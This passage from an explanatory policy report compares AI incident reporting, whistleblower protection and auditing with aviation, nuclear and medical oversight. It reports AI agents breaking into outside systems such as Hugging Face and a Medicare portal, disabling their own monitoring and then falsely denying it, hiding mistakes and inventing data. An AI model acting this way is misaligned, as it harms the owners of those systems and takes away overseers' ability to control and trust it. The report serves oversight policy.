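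But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, and the study focused on the agents' behaviour. A team had noticed the message board six weeks before that period, and on-call staff had decided to let the tests continue ten days before it. The study therefore didn't explain why OpenAI had failed to act on its warnings. OpenAI said that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and that it was still reviewing the practices involved. The public learned of the two employees' emails from a newspaper a month later.

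Some commentators thought the interest in the agents distracted from the people responsible. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas, who pointed out that people had designed the experiment, weakened the safeguards and kept it running after warnings appeared.

OpenAI's changes address several of these failures. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

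For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is probably the most important change, because it makes stopping the default, as the time limits in a reactor's licence do. If the rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that the activity was harmless before letting it continue.

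OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to Reuters. In November the company announced that outside researchers would join a new security project (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026).

### Other agent incidents in 2026

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its agents had tried to break into organisations without being told to, hidden their own mistakes, invented data and put files on the public internet without permission.

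Four days later the company described two more. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing a failure the company can't explain gives outsiders a chance to help, which is one of the main benefits of reporting.

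The longest known delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). During those months, the portal's operators had no warning from OpenAI to check for damage or fix the security gap. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

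Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during tests. 杨 also names Google. Anthropic had already disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained access it wasn't supposed to have, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher.

OpenAI has disclosed the most cases of this kind, but that doesn't prove its agents behave worst. As with reports to NASA, a high number could mean more failures, better monitoring or greater honesty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, blamed the company's poor security and careless training but said its rivals were not much better. Nobody can test that opinion without a common rule on what companies must report. At present, a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them damages its reputation,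 while a less careful rival may appear safer.

### Who investigates and who is told

| Event | Who investigates | Who must or did hear, and when | Protection for people who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accident | The NTSB | The NTSB, immediately | Federal law against retaliation |
| Pilot's mistake without an accident | NASA's analysts review it | NASA, within 10 days if the pilot wants immunity | Anonymity and limited immunity |
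| Serious event at a reactor | The operator and the NRC | The NRC, within one to eight hours | Federal law against retaliation |
| Sentinel event in a hospital | The hospital | The state, for some events | Depends partly on the state |
| Serious new drug side effect | The company and the FDA | The FDA, within 15 days of the company learning of it | The FDA keeps names confidential |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI, with outside study of one week | Hugging Face and the public, about a day after OpenAI traced the attack | Company policy and, for some safety staff, California law |

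OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public quickly once it knew it was responsible. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody recognised what the warnings meant. A strict deadline for reporting incidents would have done little to shorten it, unless the deadline had also covered near misses such as the unauthorised internet access in May.

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to disclose the attack. Booth explains that California's and New York's laws require reports only of very serious incidents, such as those risking more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

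A high reporting threshold saves officials from reading thousands of trivial reports. But people in aviation and nuclear power learn much of what they know about safety from events in which nobody was hurt, and the American rules on AI exclude most such events.

### Protecting staff who speak up

A letter to OpenAI by Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, describes contract clauses under which departing employees would lose all the company shares they had earned if they ever criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the clauses in May 2024, after journalists revealed them.

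The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The New York Post (2024) reported that they wanted AI companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who speak out about safety, and to support a way to raise concerns anonymously.

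California has since made parts of this compulsory. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports and normally tell their officers and directors about them every quarter. They must update the person who raised the concern every month, whereas few hospital workers who file an incident report can count on a monthly reply.

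But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found the same problem would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Nuclear workers have broader protection, which includes contractors and applies even when the danger isn't catastrophic.

Because of their wording, the California protections might not have covered the two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives. The employees would meet the first condition if their jobs involved managing these risks, but they might still have struggled to show, months before anything happened, that weak monitoring posed a "specific and substantial danger". The protections also don't extend to talking to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about the emails.

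The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees and contractors, including when they report a serious danger that breaks no law. The bill would also stop companies from using employment agreements to remove that protection.

A legal protection helps only if staff trust it. If the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October have described their dismissal accurately, staff there can't tell which conduct will get them fired. They then have good reason not to report their mistakes, and a just culture can't work.

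### An independent investigator for AI

No American body investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive called on OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). That would help engineers, but OpenAI would still choose which records to release.

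State attorneys general can force a company to hand over records. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that others asked the company to preserve its documents. But their job is to find out whether someone broke the law. An employee who expects a lawsuit will probably talk to a lawyer before she talks to an investigator, and the lawyer may well advise her to say as little as possible.

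In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The US government later tried something similar for cybersecurity with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which first met in 2022 and combined officials with experts from private companies. In its best-known report, published in 2024, the board examined how Chinese hackers had got into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture, and Microsoft accepted the findings.

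The board also had serious weaknesses. It couldn't compel companies to cooperate, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it might investigate. Unlike the NTSB, it wasn't created by statute, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members. An AI investigator that the government could close as easily might hesitate to criticise a powerful company or the government itself.

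Such a body would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of them could earn far more at the companies they would investigate. Publishing too much about an attack could help someone repeat it. Incidents may become too numerous to investigate one by one. A report that takes two years would also describe models that nobody uses any more, but METR and Redwood finished their study about six weeks after the attack, which suggests that the delay is manageable.

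The body could investigate a few incidents a year, including near misses, and collect brief anonymous reports of the rest, as NASA does. It would need a legal right to see internal messages and interview staff, and a rule that keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits. With those powers, it could have asked OpenAI's executives what they did after receiving the two employees' emails.

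## Who checks the company from inside and outside

Staff can sign a checklist without doing the check, and managers can tell a regulator less than they know. Airlines, reactor operators, hospitals and drug makers are therefore checked by several groups, including their own auditors, other companies, insurers, accreditation bodies and government inspectors.

To do the job well, a checker needs:

- access to records, equipment and staff, ideally without warning
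- the competence to recognise a problem
- independence from the people who did the work
- a standard that defines what is good enough
- consequences for a company that falls short

A skilled, independent inspector who can read every file still achieves little if the company can put her report in a drawer.

### Auditors inside the company

American reactor operators must audit their own safety work. Criterion XVIII of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality rules calls for planned audits by trained people who have no direct responsibility for the areas they audit. An engineer who runs pump maintenance can't audit it, but she can audit fire protection. The managers responsible for the audited area must review the results, and the auditors re-audit areas where they found problems.

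In large companies, the head of internal audit usually answers to a committee of the board. Internal auditors know the company well and can ask for almost any document, but they depend on the company for their careers and rarely tell the public what they find. They can also miss the same problems their colleagues miss. After the refuelling at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2000, the plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning boric acid off the reactor head, although the engineers had left some of it there.

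### Inspectors who stay at the reactor

The NRC began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. Most sites have at least two, who work there full-time. The operator must give them an office and immediate access to the plant, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

A resident inspector might start the day by reading the overnight log and the new condition reports, then visit the control room and sit in on the planning meeting. In the afternoon, he might follow a crew to a backup generator to check whether they use the written procedure. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices inspect areas such as radiation protection.

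Resident inspectors normally move to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and they can't own shares in the companies they inspect. The operator pays roughly $300 an hour for their time but can't choose the inspector or refuse to pay because it dislikes the findings.

The NRC grades significant findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for high. A published table sets out how the agency responds as bad findings accumulate, from extra inspections to an order to shut down, so inspectors don't have to argue for consequences each time.

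Davis-Besse had resident inspectors too. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that NRC staff had known about the clogged radiation monitors and the boric acid on the air coolers. Despite their excellent access, they didn't understand what these signs meant and didn't treat corrosion from boric acid as an urgent danger. The agency had rated the plant a good performer.

### Peers and insurers

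Reactor operators founded INPO within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, knowing that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are INPO employees and others work at other companies' plants, so a shift manager from Georgia might watch a crew in Illinois handle a simulated pipe break. The team compares the plant with the best in the industry, while NRC inspectors check that the plant meets the legal minimum.

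INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant scored a 4 has to face colleagues whose businesses depend on that plant improving.

Good grades also lower what operators pay Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own jointly. It covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns, and it requires its customers to belong to INPO.

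Peer pressure can fail for years. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The letter worked partly because the NRC had already shut the reactors down.

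AI companies have no insurer like this. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect for it. Even an insurer that accepts the risk would struggle to price it, because it has no record of past AI catastrophes.

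### Hospitals and drug factories

Surveyors from the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, visit hospitals unannounced about every three years. They pick patients and retrace their care from ward to ward, asking, for example, how the nurse who gave a drug checked the dose. Medicare generally accepts the commission's accreditation as proof that a hospital meets Medicare's rules, so losing it could cost a hospital much of its income.

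The commission rarely uses this power. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that the commission had withdrawn accreditation from fewer than 1% of the hospitals that broke Medicare's rules in 2014. The hospitals pay the commission and can switch to a competitor.

It isn't clear that accreditation saves lives. A 2018 study in the *BMJ* compared about 3,300 accredited American hospitals with about 1,100 that state inspectors had reviewed instead. Within 30 days of admission, 10.2% of patients at the accredited hospitals had died, compared with 10.6% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But accreditors' visits do seem to change behaviour. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found in 2017 that Medicare patients were slightly less likely to die if they were admitted during the week of a visit than in the weeks before or after. If staff are more careful while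 accreditors are present, the accreditors see better care than most patients receive.

FDA investigators can arrive at an American drug factory without notice. They watch production, take samples and compare printed test results with the laboratory's computer records, because staff sometimes delete a failed test and run it again. They leave a written list of problems, and the company normally replies within 15 working days. The FDA can then send a public warning, block imports or refuse to approve new drugs from the site. If a factory refuses or delays an inspection, its drugs legally count as unfit for sale.

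The FDA has often given foreign drug factories weeks of warning before an inspection. In 2014 it tried short-notice and surprise inspections in India, and the share of inspections that led to the most serious findings rose by almost 60%, according to Katherine Eban's book *Bottle of Lies*.

### When Boeing checked itself

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The FAA has good reasons to delegate, since Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, and the agency told Congress in 2019 that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

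The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the transportation department's inspector general. That year, Boeing surveyed the employees authorised to do this work. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

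MCAS was the software that later forced two of the aircraft into fatal dives. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal part of the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees, in rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not, and they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

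Boeing's authorised employees had better access to the aircraft and knew more about it than most government inspectors could. But Boeing paid and promoted them while competing with Airbus for orders. The FAA also relied on Boeing to tell it when a delegated matter had become important enough to take back.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 by letting manufacturers' authorised employees contact the FAA directly and letting the FAA fine companies that interfere with their work. The agency also can't delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react, such as the assumption that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault within seconds. The FAA had already taken over the final check of each finished 737 MAX in 2019.

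The reforms haven't solved everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had removed four bolts without recording the job and never put them back. The next month, a group of experts that Congress had asked for reported that Boeing managers could still retaliate against the authorised employees, for example over pay. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited production. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the final checks on some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA.

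### Internal audit at AI companies

No American agency delegated safety checks to AI companies. They do the checking because, for the most part, nobody else had the job.

Stelling and colleagues found that most AI companies' safety frameworks leave out internal audit. Methods for it do exist. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a step-by-step procedure for auditing an AI system from inside the company before launch. They borrowed parts of it from aerospace, including the tables engineers use to trace component failures.

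Internal checks sometimes catch lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed several small lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late. But a missed deadline is easy to spot, and the eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers mattered far more.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

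1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor and a board committee added. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the other steps.

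The accord has no stated penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Reactor operators police each other through INPO, but INPO has its own inspectors and grading scale, and an insurer acts on the grades. The accord provides none of these, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

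A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since given the accord some structure. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

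| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give a group of its own staff the job of watching over its models' safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is keeping to the accord |

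The dates are useful because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. But as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also start a month before the companies settle the minimum standards, which the companies write themselves.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to do most of their work shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the finished model can't judge those procedures. Apollo sells this kind of work, but what happened supports its argument, because OpenAI's monitors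 did not cover the tests in which the attack occurred.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

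Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company. METR fits this description well. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture, which formed a business group in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Evaluators whose colleagues earn money from a product's success have a conflict of interest, even if they are careful themselves.

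Financial auditors can have a conflict of interest when they sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

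OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; probably also the company's monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
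| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Both are long compared with the days or weeks that outside testers often get, but a resident inspector may stay at a nuclear reactor for years.

The terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limit what the assessors can tell the public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

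That last right is valuable because readers will know that something is missing. But the restriction covers information from employees, one of the best sources an auditor has. Much of what the public knows about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack came from employees' emails and interviews. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had rejected a safeguard, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

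NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House accord and praises the choice of assessors. He is also glad that OpenAI is getting Goodfire's help, though he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for that, but it is awkward for an independent assessor to work for a company that might later buy it.

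The American government has its own testing centre in the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked the centre's officials in November to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. Government testers don't need the companies' business, but politicians who want a particular answer can pressure them.

### Levels of assurance

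"Independently audited" can mean that someone read a company's documents for a week or searched its computers for a year. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels to show which kind of audit a company has had.

Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At level 2 they see more private information, depend less on the company's word, and examine the whole organisation. At level 3 they take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are possible yet, partly because nobody has the technical tools.

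Apollo's access at OpenAI goes beyond level 1, since it includes unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. It falls short of level 2 because it covers only one set of questions and the rule on employees' statements leaves Apollo partly dependent on the company's word.

An audit of an AI company can quickly go out of date, because the company may change its model or filters the week after the auditors leave. An audit of a bank's 2025 accounts, by contrast, remains true of 2025. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before taking jobs at the companies they audit, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" like the one Congress created after Enron.

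Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors, in her case about the White House accord. She runs a company that sells such audits, and several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties but also stand to gain if audits become common. The proposal is a design, so it can't show that audits would prevent accidents, and the evidence from hospitals is a reason for caution.

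### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. The law forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue.

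New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

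Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to cancel an audit that is going badly. The requirement does not start until 2028, which gives auditing firms time to hire and train people, but frontier companies will release many more models before the first audit begins.

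Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early enough and found nobody qualified. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's staff have much less experience with such powers than NRC or FDA inspectors do.

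Courts provide a slower check. Duball reports that a class action filed in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer-crime law in the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but only after something has gone wrong.

### An industry standards body

By mid-September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, checks whether they comply, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules.

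Those legal powers matter more than the name, because without them a company that failed the test could leave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She would add agreed ways to measure safety, a duty to fix what testers find, and channels for telling outsiders about failed checks. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law that OpenAI supports, would at least make outside evaluators compulsory.

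The best evidence for voluntary schemes comes from the older industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, examines such schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories. It draws four lessons from each industry and concludes that voluntary schemes can make AI safer without overburdening companies, because the schemes use knowledge the companies already have. It makes five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in 2023, and two to national regulators.

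In the US, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA study accident data and agree on remedies through the voluntary Commercial Aviation Safety Team. In 1998 the team aimed to cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 80% within ten years, and the risk fell by 83%. Better aircraft and navigation equipment contributed, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the team. The FAA could also make a remedy compulsory. INPO likewise works alongside a regulator that can close a nuclear plant. The history is therefore stronger evidence for adding voluntary schemes to regulation than for replacing regulation with them.

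After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a national commission recommended that oil companies create a safety body like INPO and keep it separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. The companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute anyway. AI companies could avoid this mistake by giving a standards body its own staff and budget, and a board on which the companies don't have a majority.

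### What a bad report would lead to

The judgements in this table use the five requirements for a good checker.

| Scheme | Access | Competence | Independence | Standard | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Full, without warning | High, with gaps | Strong | Licence and federal rules | Up to shutdown |
| INPO | Full, by agreement | Very high | Moderate; operators fund it | Best industry practice | Grades and premiums |
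| Joint Commission | Good, without warning | High | Moderate; hospitals pay and can switch | Detailed | Serious but rare |
| FDA factory inspection | Good, often announced abroad | High | Strong | Federal manufacturing rules | Warnings, import bans |
| Boeing's authorised employees, before 2020 | Full | Very high | Weak | Federal rules | The FAA's, if it learned of the problem |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad | High | Fairly strong, but Anthropic invites it | Mostly Anthropic's own claims | A public report |
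| OpenAI's four assessors | Limited to agreed projects | High | Varies | Questions agreed with OpenAI | Mostly public reports |
| White House accord | Up to the company | Not specified | Promised | Companies write it | None stated |
| California and New York laws | Mainly documents and incident reports | Still developing | Strong | Largely the company's own framework | Modest fines |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Untested | Depends on who enters the market | Required by law | Untested | Untested |
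| EU code and AI Act | Broad legal powers | Still developing | Strong | The code and the Act | Large fines |

Compared with their counterparts in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, AI evaluators are strongest in competence. METR's staff probably understand frontier models better than any government inspector does. The voluntary AI schemes are weakest in the consequences they impose.

Suppose Apollo concludes next spring that OpenAI's monitors would probably miss a model that was working against the company. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove some of the evidence, and Apollo would publish the rest. OpenAI's chief executive might delay the next model, or the board's safety committee might halt it. If both let the release go ahead, Apollo could only explain its findings in public. California could act only if OpenAI had broken its own framework, misled people or failed to report something.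 The European Commission could demand the evidence and impose a fine, but the fine would probably come long after the model's release.

If inspectors found that a reactor's alarms would probably miss a serious leak, the operator would have to show that the alarms met the terms of its licence. If it couldn't, it would have to fix them within the time the licence allowed or begin shutting down the reactor.

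## Why the organisations differ

A reactor operator whose alarms would miss a leak has to repair them or shut down, while an AI company with an equally poor monitor can still release its model. The obvious explanation is that the law regulates reactors closely and AI models hardly at all. This doesn't explain why the rules for American airlines and reactors, which were also light at first, became strict, or how much of those industries' safety comes from the rules.

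Other explanations include accidents, lawsuits, shared reputation, competition, investors and the nature of software. Each can be tested against history. If accidents create good safety organisations, for example, industries should improve after accidents and not before. Several things usually change at once, which makes it hard to isolate one cause, but these tests rule out the simplest version of most of the explanations.

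### Law and licensing

A legal duty applies to careful and careless companies alike. American aviation had no such federal duty until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, enforce traffic rules and maintain navigation aids. According to the FAA's account of its origins, aviation industry leaders urged Congress to act because they thought the industry could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

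Flying remained dangerous in the first years after the Act. Three years after it passed, American aviation had one of its worst years, with 24 fatal accidents, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety*. Time's *1.66% Safer* used official records for early 1930 to estimate that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled aircraft might die in the 282nd year, after about 2.8 million miles. The government's own Air Mail Service had done nearly as well before the Act, flying about 2.5 million miles in a year with one fatal accident, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. One accident is too few to prove much, but the comparison does not suggest that the law had an immediate effect.

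Time also estimated that someone who covered the same distance on other flights, such as lessons and joyrides, might die in the 36th year. Scheduled flying was therefore about eight times safer, and federal law covered both kinds of flying at the time. By 1934, accident figures in Time implied about one fatal airline accident per five million miles. Congressional Digest credits the long decline in fatal accidents largely to better aircraft, maintenance and navigation. The government provided some of the navigation equipment, so the effects of law and technology are hard to separate.

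American nuclear regulation tightened around 1970, almost a decade before the Three Mile Island accident. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared reactors before and after a court ruled in 1971 that the regulator had to assess environmental effects itself. Reactors licensed to operate before the ruling had waited an average of 21 months for their licences, while those under review at the time waited 46. Reactors whose reviews took 10% longer later reported about 4% fewer minor safety incidents, although Benson warns that his data can't show that the extra scrutiny was the cause.

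The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, got its operating licence in 1978, after years of this tougher regulation, and melted down the next year. Most of the safety benefit of legal duties probably comes slowly, as inspectors, records and equipment accumulate. Most AI companies have had such duties for less than a year.

### Accidents that everyone could see

A visible accident gives politicians a reason to act and makes it harder for managers to believe that their own company is safe. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* explains that people in aviation call this pattern the "tombstone mentality" because the deaths usually come before the rules.

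Plane crashes killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, in 1931 and a US senator in 1935. In 1938 Congress created an independent aviation authority with a board to investigate accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress held hearings but, according to Business Jet Traveler, created a stronger agency only in 1958, after two more collisions had killed another 61 people.

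The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 changed the nuclear power industry, although it killed no one. Early that morning, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

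The accident at Three Mile Island released a small amount of radiation, with no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The regulator still changed its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident had the "greatest impact on nuclear regulation of any single event in history". By the NRC's count, unplanned reactor shutdowns fell almost tenfold between 1985 and 2007. The count starts six years after the accident, and owners also had a financial reason to keep their plants running, so the decline is only indirect evidence of the accident's effect.

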